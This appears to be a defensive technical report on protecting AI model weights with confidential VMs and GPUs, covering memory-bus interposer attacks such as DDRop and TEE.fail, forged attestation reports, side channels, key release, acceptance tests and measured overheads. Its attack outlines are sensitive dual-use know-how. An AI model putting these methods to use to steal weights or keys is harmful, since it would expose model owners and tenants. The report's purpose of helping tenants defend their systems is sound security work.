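|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
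| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, and a way around SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, but a stronger integrity mode helps. AMD excludes physical attacks |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's provisioning key from a server, and signing keys from an AMD guest | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no mitigation planned |
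| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Plaintext memory of a TDX guest, and a forged launch measurement | Both: outside their threat models |

WireTap recorded traffic with second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them its secret seed.

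Battering RAM, a device built by researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham, redirected memory addresses so that the attacker could reach protected data. KU Leuven put its cost below 50 euros. It evades a check that servers make at startup for this kind of redirection. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, the TDX mode that stores the 28-bit code, gives more protection on 5th generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 with P-cores.

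Most servers built for H100 or B200 GPUs use DDR5 memory, which neither of these attacks works on. The TEE.fail attack showed that DDR5 is also vulnerable. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues carried out the attack with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated analysers, although earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), which the server's operator already has.

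AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory bus. An attack using such a device extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a guest on Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding.

### DDRop and the debug attribute

DDRop is the most serious of the four for a tenant with weights in host memory, because it can expose the memory itself as well as keys. The device makes a memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to corrupt the page tables of a TDX guest they controlled, which gave that guest access to any physical address on the server.

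They then altered the debug attribute of another guest. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so an attacker would need two attempts on average. The hypervisor could then use TDX's debugging functions to copy that guest's memory in plaintext. Afterwards the researchers restored the original settings, and the guest kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

An attacker who changed the debug attribute of a guest with 140 GB of weights in private memory could read all of them. Checking the attribute before sending the key wouldn't help, because the attacker changes it afterwards. The migration flaw CVE-2025-30513 had the same effect, but Intel could fix that flaw in software.

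On TDX, DDRop can attack another guest only in the default mode, logical integrity. Cryptographic integrity mode prevents this, so a tenant should ask the operator to use it. In either mode, an attacker can still forge the launch measurement of their own guest. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker then works entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which a tenant or an honest administrator might notice, but this one runs at the memory's normal speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers are releasing the board designs and attack code, so an operator wouldn't have to repeat the research.

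### How a stolen key makes any machine look protected

A tenant's key server trusts an attestation report because of its signature. On Intel servers, Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine, and that key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from a server that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report, on any computer.

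Suppose a key server releases the disk key for the 140 GB model only to a TDX guest with the right measurement and debugging off. A thief starts an ordinary virtual machine and uses a stolen provisioning key to forge a report with those values. The report's signatures are valid, so the key server sends the disk key to a machine without TDX protection. The thief doesn't need to touch the tenant's server, because the provisioning key could come from a different server, such as one in someone's garage.

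This theft works on Intel's processors because the key passes through main memory. AMD's security processor signs SEV-SNP reports itself, so TEE.fail didn't yield AMD's attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's 2021 server generation, that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret should be able to sign reports for any firmware version, so a report from a Milan server is now much weaker evidence than one from a newer generation.

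DDRop forges reports without stealing a key. The attacker starts a guest with a back door, overwrites its launch measurement with that of a trusted guest, and requests a report. The TDX module then produces a correctly signed report that contains the false measurement.

**GPU attestation.** Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a notebook service and a language-model front end without a confidential VM, and both passed NVIDIA's check. This showed that a valid GPU report doesn't prove the GPU is attached to the machine presenting it. The researchers didn't read GPU memory or break the encryption on the PCIe link in this experiment.

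If the report on the VM is forged, the software that checks the GPU may be the attacker's, so its report on the GPU can't be trusted. A key server that checks the two reports separately can therefore send the disk key to a machine with no protected GPU. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in June 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it.

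### Proving who keeps the machine

Deterministic encryption can't be fixed on current processors, so several remedies are meant to keep secrets off machines that attackers control. The simplest is a list of approved processors. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the key server refuses any chip whose identifier isn't on the list.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization managing a server sign a certificate for the server's chip identifier. The key server compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. Evidence forged with a provisioning key stolen from a server elsewhere fails the comparison, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's chip. In Sakurai's prototype, the check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The organization can also revoke the certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

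Vendors offer alternatives. AMD can give a cloud company its own signing key, the VLEK, which shows that a report came from that company's servers. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner signs the machine's identifier. Data Center Execution Assurance uses a TPM, a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent, to link a guest to a known data centre. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company and has a competing design, criticizes this last approach as slower and open to attacks on the TPM.

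These checks work well against an outsider posing as a reputable cloud company, but they don't protect against the company itself. Sakurai's threat model assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organization's servers, but a dishonest operator can sign a certificate for a server with an interposer already in it. A tenant who distrusts the operator's technicians needs evidence of physical controls from someone else, such as an auditor who inspects the racks.

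### What side channels reveal

A side channel leaks information through how a program runs, such as its timing or the memory it uses. The host can carry out many of these attacks without an interposer. It can interrupt a guest so often that the guest completes only about one instruction at a time, a technique called single-stepping. After each instruction, the host checks which parts of the processor's cache or memory the guest has used. If the program reads different addresses depending on whether a bit of a key is 0 or 1, the host learns that bit.

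*Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two attacks of this type on TDX, TDXdown and TDXploit. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a later study by researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, who inferred sensitive data from a guest's memory accesses. Intel leaves the defence to software inside the guest, which should avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Google's review of TDX 1.5 also did not cover this type of leak, so it is not evidence that TDX resists it.

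Changes in ciphertext can reveal a key even when the program always takes the same time. TEE.fail attacked OpenSSL code that was designed to avoid timing leaks but looked up values from a small table according to pieces of the key. The attack could identify each value by its ciphertext.

Weights are much harder to extract than keys, partly because of their size, which is also an obstacle for the covert channel between GPU partitions. At 1,000 bits per second, a side channel would leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but it would take about 35 years to leak the 140 GB model.

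An observer can also learn less from weights. An ordinary layer reads all its weights in the same order whatever their values, so an observer can't infer the values from the order. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which is eight 16-bit weights with 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many for an observer to build a useful table of ciphertexts. The weights don't change during inference, so there are no changes in ciphertext to compare.

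A possible counterexample is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. This is weak evidence that very large models are at risk. The same timeline credits TEE.fail with extracting AMD's attestation keys, which Chuang and colleagues don't claim. But a tenant running a small model on a CPU shouldn't assume that its weights are safe from side channels.

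### One small key can give the whole model

The size of the weights protects them less than the calculation suggests, because the operator often already stores an encrypted copy and needs only the disk key to read it. Changing the key after a theft doesn't help if the operator kept the file encrypted with the old one.

The traffic to the GPU has the same weakness. The host can record the ciphertext in the staging buffer while the model loads. To decrypt it, the host would then need only the session keys, which the guest keeps in private memory.

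The private key that protects an AES key's delivery may be easier to get than the AES key itself, because a random AES key doesn't leak through a small table as OpenSSL's signing key did. TEE.fail demonstrated this kind of attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share one master key. The researchers extracted one machine's private key for key exchange and used it to obtain the master key, which decrypted the whole network's confidential data. For the same reason, a thief could target the connection over which a key server sends a disk key.

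### Attacks that need only software

Some flaws let an operator attack without an interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how ETH Zurich researchers attacked the circuits that route memory traffic in AMD processors. Altered motherboard firmware could leave SEV-SNP's page ownership table without proper protection. The host could then turn on debugging after attestation and read any guest's memory, with a reported success rate of 100%. It could also forge attestation reports.

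The team confirmed Fabricked on Zen 5, and AMD has released firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. Google's first confidential TPU system, the TPU 8tx, uses 5th generation EPYC hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Its tenants therefore depend on the same kind of update.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a host run code inside a guest. Researchers used it to recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. AMD issued microcode updates for the flaw in 2025. For the most sensitive guests, the researchers advise operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

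AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a hypervisor could make the security processor read stale memory, so old data can be a problem even without a device on the bus. TDX has had further flaws, including CVE-2026-20885, which Intel rates at 7.0 out of 10 and for which it supplies a firmware fix.

### Ranking the attacks by effort

The table ranks the attacks by how much effort they would take an operator who can visit the server freely, starting with the least. The ranking is a judgement, since these studies don't measure effort on a common scale. For an employee who works remotely, software side channels would be easier than DDRop.

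| Attack | What the operator needs | What it could expose | Demonstrated on a server GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in outdated firmware, such as Fabricked | Control of the host and its firmware | All the guest's private memory | No |
| Forged report | An attestation or provisioning key that someone has already stolen | Any key or weights the tenant sends | Partly. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with another computer's GPU report |
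| DDRop | $159 in parts, a brief visit and control of the host | All private memory of a TDX guest in default mode | No |
| Software side channels | Control of the host, and expert work on each target program | Mainly keys and other small secrets | No |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 of equipment, a visit and control of the host | Signing, provisioning and key-exchange keys | No GPU memory read. The stolen provisioning key made the forged report possible |
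| Decrypting recorded GPU traffic | A recording of the model loading, and the session keys | All weights sent during the recording | No. The Hermes attack used unencrypted traffic on consumer GPUs |
| Probing GPU memory chips | Opening the GPU's package without destroying it | Weights, if the memory is plaintext | No |

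## Setting up and checking an inference job

The operator stores an encrypted copy of the model and needs only the disk key to decrypt it, so the main task in setting up an inference job is to control that key. The tenant should release it only to a confidential VM and GPU that pass attestation, then keep the decrypted weights in protected memory.

### The procedure, and how each step fails

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a procedure for companies that run a model on someone else's machines. The steps below follow its order and add precautions for disks and dumps.

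1. The tenant builds the guest image, records the measurements it should produce, and encrypts the model file before uploading it. The key goes to a key server that the operator doesn't control. If someone leaves an unencrypted copy in a backup or a conversion job's output, no error appears, so the tenant has to search for such copies.
2. The operator configures the firmware, puts the GPU in confidential mode and starts the VM from the tenant's image. A missing setting should stop the launch with an error that names it.
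3. The key server sends the guest a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Software in the guest collects the CPU report, the GPU report and the guest's measurements, all tied to that nonce. A report recorded earlier has the wrong nonce, so it fails the next step.
4. The key server compares the evidence with the expected values. A mismatch should produce a refusal with a reason code. The cause may be innocent, such as a firmware update or an expired certificate.
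5. The key server encrypts the disk key with a public key from the guest's report, so only that guest can decrypt it. If the key server is down, the job doesn't start, and the error should name the key and the policy version.
6. The guest decrypts the model in private memory. If the loader writes the decrypted file to an unencrypted disk, the job still runs normally. The only sign is a file about the size of the model on that disk.
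7. Software in the guest sets the GPU to "ready", and the loader sends the weights to it over the encrypted path. If anything later sets the ready state back to 0, the driver fails to load, and NVIDIA says the only remedy is to reset the entire VM.
8. The tenant confirms that dumps, swap and hibernation are off or go to an encrypted disk, and the service begins to accept requests. If one of them is still on, the first sign may be a dump file on the operator's storage.

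The settings in step 8 belong in the guest image, so that they already apply when the key arrives.

Mistakes in steps 2 to 5 usually stop the job, which inconveniences the tenant but protects the weights. Mistakes in steps 1, 6 and 8 are more dangerous because the model keeps answering requests.

The tenant should also check what the serving program moves out of GPU memory. For each conversation, the program stores intermediate results called the KV cache, and it may move some of them to host memory or disk when the GPU is full. The KV cache contains customers' data, so it needs an encrypted disk for the same reason the weights do. Model layers moved to host memory are safe from the host if they stay in private memory. Asad and Grunseid advise against both kinds of offloading because the encrypted path to the GPU is slow.

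### Where to keep the key

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows for two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the other, which stays in the key server, encrypts the first. The guest sends the encrypted first key along with its attestation report, and the key server decrypts it and returns it in a form that only the guest can read. The paper considers three places for the key server:

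| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's key service | May already support attestation checks | Someone who takes over the tenant's administrator account, or the operator itself, can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
| The tenant's own server, outside that cloud | The operator can't edit the policy | The tenant has to secure the server and its connection, and write the attestation checks correctly |
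| Inside the confidential VM | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve through a restart |

The first option is the most convenient, but it is unsuitable for a tenant who distrusts the operator. The second suits most such tenants. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs the key. At a minimum, the tenant should log every release of the key. If the log shows a release when no machine was starting, someone may be stealing the model.

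For containers, NVIDIA uses a key server called Trustee, which has three parts. One communicates with guests and releases keys, another checks the hardware evidence, and the third stores the expected values. The third part needs as much protection as the keys, because anyone who can add a value to it can get an image with a back door approved.

### Building an image that the tenant can recognize

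A measurement is only a hash, so the tenant also has to protect the server that builds the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this server is an attractive target. An attacker who controls it could add code that leaks the weights, and the tenant would then record the bad image's hash as the correct one.

The preferred safeguard is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical image. Two teams can build the image on separate machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, one of the machines may be compromised, or the build may not be fully reproducible. If a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, which is slower and less certain.

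The image is normally unencrypted, so it must not contain passwords or keys. It should also include as little outside software as possible, since any library in it could leak the weights.

The launch measurement covers only what the host loads when the VM starts. The tenant can extend it to the system disk by putting the disk's hash in the measured part and having the guest check the disk against that hash. Otherwise an operator could keep the approved kernel and replace the programs on the disk.

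### The attestation checklist

The key server should check every item in this table and withhold the key if any is wrong or missing. The names in code style are fields in the Intel and AMD reports.

| Item | Where to find it | Value to require |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | CPU and GPU reports | Valid certificates from Intel or AMD and from NVIDIA, none expired or revoked |
| Nonce | `REPORTDATA` (TDX), `REPORT_DATA` (SEV-SNP) and the GPU report | The number the key server has just issued |
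| Debug attribute | `DEBUG` in the TDX attributes or SEV-SNP policy | Off |
| Migration | `MIGRATABLE` and the agent hash (TDX), `MIGRATE_MA` (SEV-SNP) | Off, with an agent hash of zero on TDX. If the tenant allows migration, only an agent it has approved |
| CPU firmware | Security versions in the CPU report | At or above the tenant's minimum |
| Guest image | `MRTD` and the `RTMR` values (TDX), `MEASUREMENT` (SEV-SNP) | Exactly the values from the tenant's build |
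| Processor identity | Chip identifier or certificate | On the tenant's list of approved machines |
| GPU firmware and driver | GPU report | Versions the tenant has approved |
| GPU mode | GPU report and the driver in the guest | Confidential mode on, or Protected PCIe for several Hopper GPUs, with devtools mode off |
| Number of GPUs | GPU reports | One valid report for each GPU in the VM |

After each security fix, the tenant has to raise the minimum firmware version. It should first ask whether the operator has installed the update, because raising the minimum before then will make the next restart fail.

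The key server should check the CPU and GPU evidence together, because a GPU report from another computer can pass when checked alone. It is safest to build the GPU-checking software into the measured guest image. The key server first confirms that the guest is running this image, so it has reason to trust the result of the guest's GPU check.

### Acceptance tests

Before sending real weights, the tenant should test the setup with the operator, using a dummy key and a public model. These tests come from NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, except for the devtools test and the two searches for a marker.

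| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Start the approved image | The dummy key arrives, but only after attestation succeeds | The key server's decision and log |
| Change the image, the number of virtual CPUs or the launch policy | No key | A refusal that names the changed measurement |
| Turn off the GPU's confidential mode, then try devtools mode | No key in either case | The GPU's mode and the reason for refusal |
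| Let a certificate expire | No key | The error and the certificate's name |
| Disconnect the key server and restart the VM | The service doesn't start | The error, with the key's name |
| Disable the key and restart the VM | Decryption fails | The refusal and the guest's startup log |
| Try to log in through SSH, the console or a debugger | Each attempt fails | Host and guest logs |
| Dump the running guest from the host and search for a marker | The command fails, or the private marker is missing from the file | The file's size and the search results |
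| Crash the guest's kernel and search its disk from the host | No dump, or one with no readable marker | The search results |

For the host dump, a program in the guest generates two long random numbers as markers. It writes many copies of the first to private memory and puts the second in a shared buffer. The operator then dumps the guest's memory to a file, and the tenant searches the file for both markers.

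If the second marker appears and the first doesn't, the dump captured the guest's memory but no readable private data. If neither appears, the file may be empty or compressed, and the test is inconclusive. It helps to run the test first on an ordinary VM, where both markers should appear. The markers must not cross an unencrypted network or be stored on an unencrypted disk, where the operator could copy them without the dump.

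To check the guest's own dump, the operator puts the marker in the memory of a program that stands in for the model server. The operator searches the disk from the host, because a search inside the guest would read the decrypted contents and find the marker even if the disk encryption worked.

A clean result shows that these methods failed on this machine on the day of the test. The operator may have other tools, and the real job may run on a machine with different settings. The operator could also have run the dump command incorrectly, on purpose or by accident. No software test would reveal an interposer in a memory slot, and these tests wouldn't reveal an undiscovered flaw.

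Much of the system is also closed to inspection. The security company Census Labs tested Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services and found that the main procedures worked as expected, but it couldn't independently verify the firmware they depend on. Acceptance tests are good at catching configuration mistakes, and the tenant should repeat them after every major update.

### Measured cost on Blackwell

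Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 benchmark is the most useful guide to current overhead. They ran each job with and without protection on the same server and disks, using an Intel Xeon 6767P processor and eight B200 GPUs. They work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they report unflattering results.

Each request in the MiniMax rows had 1,024 tokens of input. A token is a word or part of a word.

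| GPUs | Model and software | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched SGLang | 32 requests at once, 2,048 tokens of output | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | Same | Same | 2.8% to 3.6% |
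| 8 B200s | Same | 32 requests at once, 256 tokens of output | 14.4% |

SGLang is a program for serving language models. The standard version normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy. The patch avoids this wait by moving the copying to a separate thread.

Comparing the first two rows overstates the patch's effect, because the second model is much larger and large models tend to lose less performance. But Asad and Grunseid report that the patch cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is about the same as without protection. The patch wasn't yet standard in serving software, so a tenant should check for it before accepting a supplier's estimate.

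With several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting NVLink traffic. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the overhead takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the overhead and still gave 94% of the throughput.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that protected workloads run at 98% of unprotected performance. The benchmark shows this is possible with the right software and workload, but a tenant shouldn't budget for it without testing first. If a service needs 20 servers without protection, a 3% performance loss raises the number to 21, and a 39% loss raises it to 33.

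### Why loading and small batches suffer most

NVIDIA's driver uses about one processor core per GPU to encrypt the data it sends, and adding threads doesn't speed it up. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one thread sent 10.2 GB per second, while sixteen sent only 5.4.

Large transfers to the GPU in confidential mode ran at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, and no explanation is given for the difference. Without protection, the speed was 51.6 GB per second. The 140 GB model from the earlier examples would take 14 to 40 seconds to send to one B200 in confidential mode, compared with about 3 seconds on an unprotected machine. The delay matters little over a two-week run but a lot if the server changes models every few minutes. Several GPUs can load in parallel because each has its own encrypted session.

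Small batches suffer from a fixed cost. To generate tokens, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. A test of Qwen3.5-9B, using vLLM with eight requests at once, needed about 185 commands per step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured difference was close to this. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, an increase of about 50%. A larger batch gives the GPU more work per step but needs about the same number of commands, so the same delay would add only 15% to a step that took 15 milliseconds without protection.

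Software can also use CUDA graphs to combine many commands into one. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but 4% longer when it sent them as a single graph. Asad and Grunseid consider using CUDA graphs the most effective single setting for reducing the slowdown.

### The 2025 studies and the first Hopper figures

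Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, studied a server that switched among three models of 16 to 27 GB, with one H100 that held one model at a time. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server completed 70% of requests on time without protection and 50% with it. With an 80-second deadline, it completed over 90% on time either way.

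Most of this loss came from loading models, so the study provides little evidence about a server that keeps one model in place. But a tenant with several small models has good reason to give each one its own GPU, or to choose models that fit on a GPU together.

Chrapek and colleagues tested that simpler case by running Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on an H100 rented from Azure. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. A confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine with no GPU when batches were small, but the two cost about the same at a batch size of 128.

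Splitting a model across several servers adds further overhead. According to Chrapek and colleagues, confidential GPU machines had to pass data between servers through the CPU, at about 3 GB per second instead of 40. Asad and Grunseid describe the same restriction on Blackwell but didn't measure its effect. A tenant should therefore try to fit the whole model on one server.

The earliest of these studies, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), is mainly of historical interest. It tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an H100, one request at a time. Protection reduced throughput by 6.9% and made users wait 19% longer for the first token. On the faster H200, the figures were 8.8% and 21%. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable loss on the H100.

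The 2024 losses were much smaller than those of unpatched software on Blackwell. A likely reason is that a faster GPU finishes each step sooner, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time. The difference between the H100 and the H200 fits this explanation, although nobody has tested it by running the same model and software on all three GPUs.

### Twenty replicas and a round of maintenance

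Suppose a service runs 20 replicas of a model, each on its own server, and needs 17 of them at its busiest. The operator stops each server twice a month, and a replica takes 10 minutes to restart, pass attestation and load its weights. The service loses 400 replica-minutes a month out of 864,000, or 0.05% of its capacity. If the operator stops one server at a time, at least 19 replicas are always running and users shouldn't notice.

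The key server is a bigger risk. Running replicas don't need it because their weights are already in memory, but a replica that restarts can't load its weights without the key. Suppose the operator stops a server every 15 minutes and the key server fails just as the round begins. After 45 minutes the operator stops the fourth server, leaving 16 replicas, which is too few for the busiest hour. The tenant can prevent this by running a second key server at another site and asking the operator to wait until each restarted replica is answering requests before stopping the next server.

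Maintenance can also cause attestation failures, because the operator often installs new firmware during the stop. If the tenant hasn't approved the new version, every replica that restarts will fail attestation. The tenant should ask for the version numbers in advance, approve them after checking the vendor's notes, and have the operator update one server first. Someone under pressure to restore service may turn off the version check, which would remove the protection just when the firmware has changed.

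An offline key server makes maintenance harder, since someone has to connect it for every restart. This is manageable with seven days' notice, but an unannounced stop could leave replicas down for hours.

Disabling the key also doesn't stop replicas that are already running. If the tenant discovers a serious flaw and wants the weights out of memory, it has to shut those machines down as well.

### Which designs are in use

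The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a reference design, not a working service. Anthropic says it is "researching and building" the technology. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the paper as a step towards future deployment. Neither statement shows that Anthropic serves its Claude models this way.

NVIDIA has published two designs that are closer to practical use, one for confidential VMs and one for containers managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. Both are for a company that wants to run another company's model next to its own data. According to NVIDIA's *Conclusion* to the VM version, the model's owner holds the keys, the customer controls the inputs and outputs, and the operator runs the machines.

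NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of the VM design by the security company Fortanix, tested on RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with AMD SEV-SNP. This is evidence that the parts work together on that hardware, but it doesn't show how the system would work on a B200 with TDX or with real customers.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with the open-source Tinfoil community on running proprietary models privately.

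Cohere, an AI developer, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service protects prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying machines. A company that wants to protect model weights instead could use much of the same hardware protection, but it would need to ask who can release the model's key and whether the guest image could leak the weights.

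The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It also predicts that these clouds will protect model weights as well as users' data, because the weights could stay encrypted until they reach the protected machines.

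## Setting up a training job, and what stays open

Training exposes a model in more places than inference does. An inference server normally receives its weights once and keeps them in GPU memory. A training job that spans several servers sends weights or gradients over the network at every step and saves its full state many times a day. The tenant has to trust every host in the job. Long runs also fail often, and engineers want profilers and memory dumps to find out why.

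Each server can start the way an inference server does, by passing the attestation checklist before it receives a key. The extra work begins when the servers exchange data.

### One training step across two servers

Suppose a tenant trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on two servers, each running one confidential VM with eight B200s. The job divides its 1,120 GB of state evenly, so each GPU holds 70 GB. Each server has half of the 16-bit weights, which is also 70 GB. One step works like this:

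1. Each guest decrypts a batch of training data in private memory and sends it to its GPUs over the encrypted path.
2. The GPUs run the batch through the model one layer at a time. Before each layer, they collect the weights they lack, partly from GPUs in the same server over NVLink and partly from the other server over the network.
3. The GPUs work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients. They have discarded the collected weights by then, so they collect them again.
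4. Each server adds up the gradients from its own GPUs and sends the other server the half that it needs.
5. Each GPU updates its own share of the weights.

In each of steps 2, 3 and 4, the two servers send each other at least 70 GB, for a total of at least 210 GB in each direction. If the traffic is unencrypted, someone who records both directions during step 2 gets all 140 GB of weights.

| Data | Where it leaves protected memory | What protects it on Blackwell |
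|---|---|---|
| Training data | Storage and the link to the GPU | The tenant's file encryption, then confidential GPU mode |
| Weights and gradients within a server | NVLink | Encryption by the GPUs |
| Weights and gradients between servers | Network cards, cables and switches | Only encryption that the tenant sets up |
| Checkpoints | The operator's storage | Only encryption that the tenant sets up |
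| Logs, profiles and dumps | Storage or a monitoring service | Only encryption that the tenant sets up |

### Direct transfer from the GPU to the network

On an ordinary training cluster, a network card reads GPU memory directly and sends the data to a card in another server, which writes it into GPU memory there. This is called GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). According to Inavolu and Hasan (2026), who work on securing such traffic, gradients, weights and checkpoints all travel between servers by RDMA. In their example of a model server, the data crosses the network unencrypted.

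GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in confidential mode. NVIDIA (2025) lists it as incompatible in its August release notes, which cover both the ordinary confidential mode and Protected PCIe. The notes separately list features that NVIDIA might enable later, and GPUDirect RDMA isn't among them.

The data therefore has to go through the CPU. The sending GPU encrypts it for the guest, and the guest decrypts it in private memory, then encrypts it again for the network. The receiving server reverses these steps. Each piece of data is encrypted and decrypted three times, and the CPUs do four of these six operations.

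If each server in the example gets the 3 GB per second that Chrapek and colleagues reported for this route, sending 210 GB takes 70 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for direct transfer. The GPUs can do some calculations during the transfer, but if those take only 10 seconds, the GPUs are idle for the other 60. Sending from several GPUs in parallel might be faster.

This route also puts weights in host memory at every step. The host's software still can't read them, but an attack on the memory bus such as DDRop could. An inference job can avoid most of that exposure by clearing the weights from host memory after loading.

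The tenant has to turn on network encryption itself. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, doesn't encrypt what it sends to other servers, so the tenant needs an encrypted tunnel that begins and ends inside the guests. Training works normally without one, so nobody may notice that it's missing. The tenant can test for this by exchanging an array filled with a known marker between servers while the operator records the network traffic, then searching the recording for the marker. It should appear with the tunnel off but not with it on.

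The network card could encrypt the traffic instead. In a talk announced by NetDevConf, Inavolu and Hasan present a way to protect RDMA with MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet traffic, on network cards that have their own processors. This protects a tenant against someone tapping the cables, but not against an operator who controls the card, because the card receives plaintext.

### Reducing what crosses the network

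The tenant can avoid the problem by training on one server if the model is small enough. Eight B200s have about 1,464 GB of usable memory. The 70-billion-parameter model's state takes up 1,120 GB, which leaves about 344 GB for intermediate results. Training a model of this size from scratch on eight GPUs would take far too long, but fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) may be practical.

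If the job needs two servers, the tenant can put half of the layers on each one instead of splitting every layer between them. Only intermediate results and their gradients then cross the network. For a batch of one million tokens, with 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, this is about 16 GB in each direction. At 3 GB per second, each transfer takes about 5 seconds. The servers sometimes have to wait for each other, but neither holds the whole model.

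Newer hardware may make a bigger difference. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, runs protected jobs at close to unencrypted speed across the whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds that the system encrypts the fast connections between chips. Both accounts rely on NVIDIA's own statements. If those are accurate, a job that fits in one rack could use encrypted NVLink for all its exchanges between GPUs.

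Jobs too large for one rack would still need the network. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains that NVLink connects the GPUs within a rack, while separate network cards connect the racks. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, but doesn't say whether that includes direct transfers from a GPU in confidential mode. A tenant should find this out before planning a large run on Rubin.

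### Measured cost of encrypting gradients

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the overhead of encrypting the gradients that GPUs exchange over NVLink. Each GPU in their tests held a complete copy of the model and trained it on different data. The GPUs then added up their gradients to keep the copies identical.

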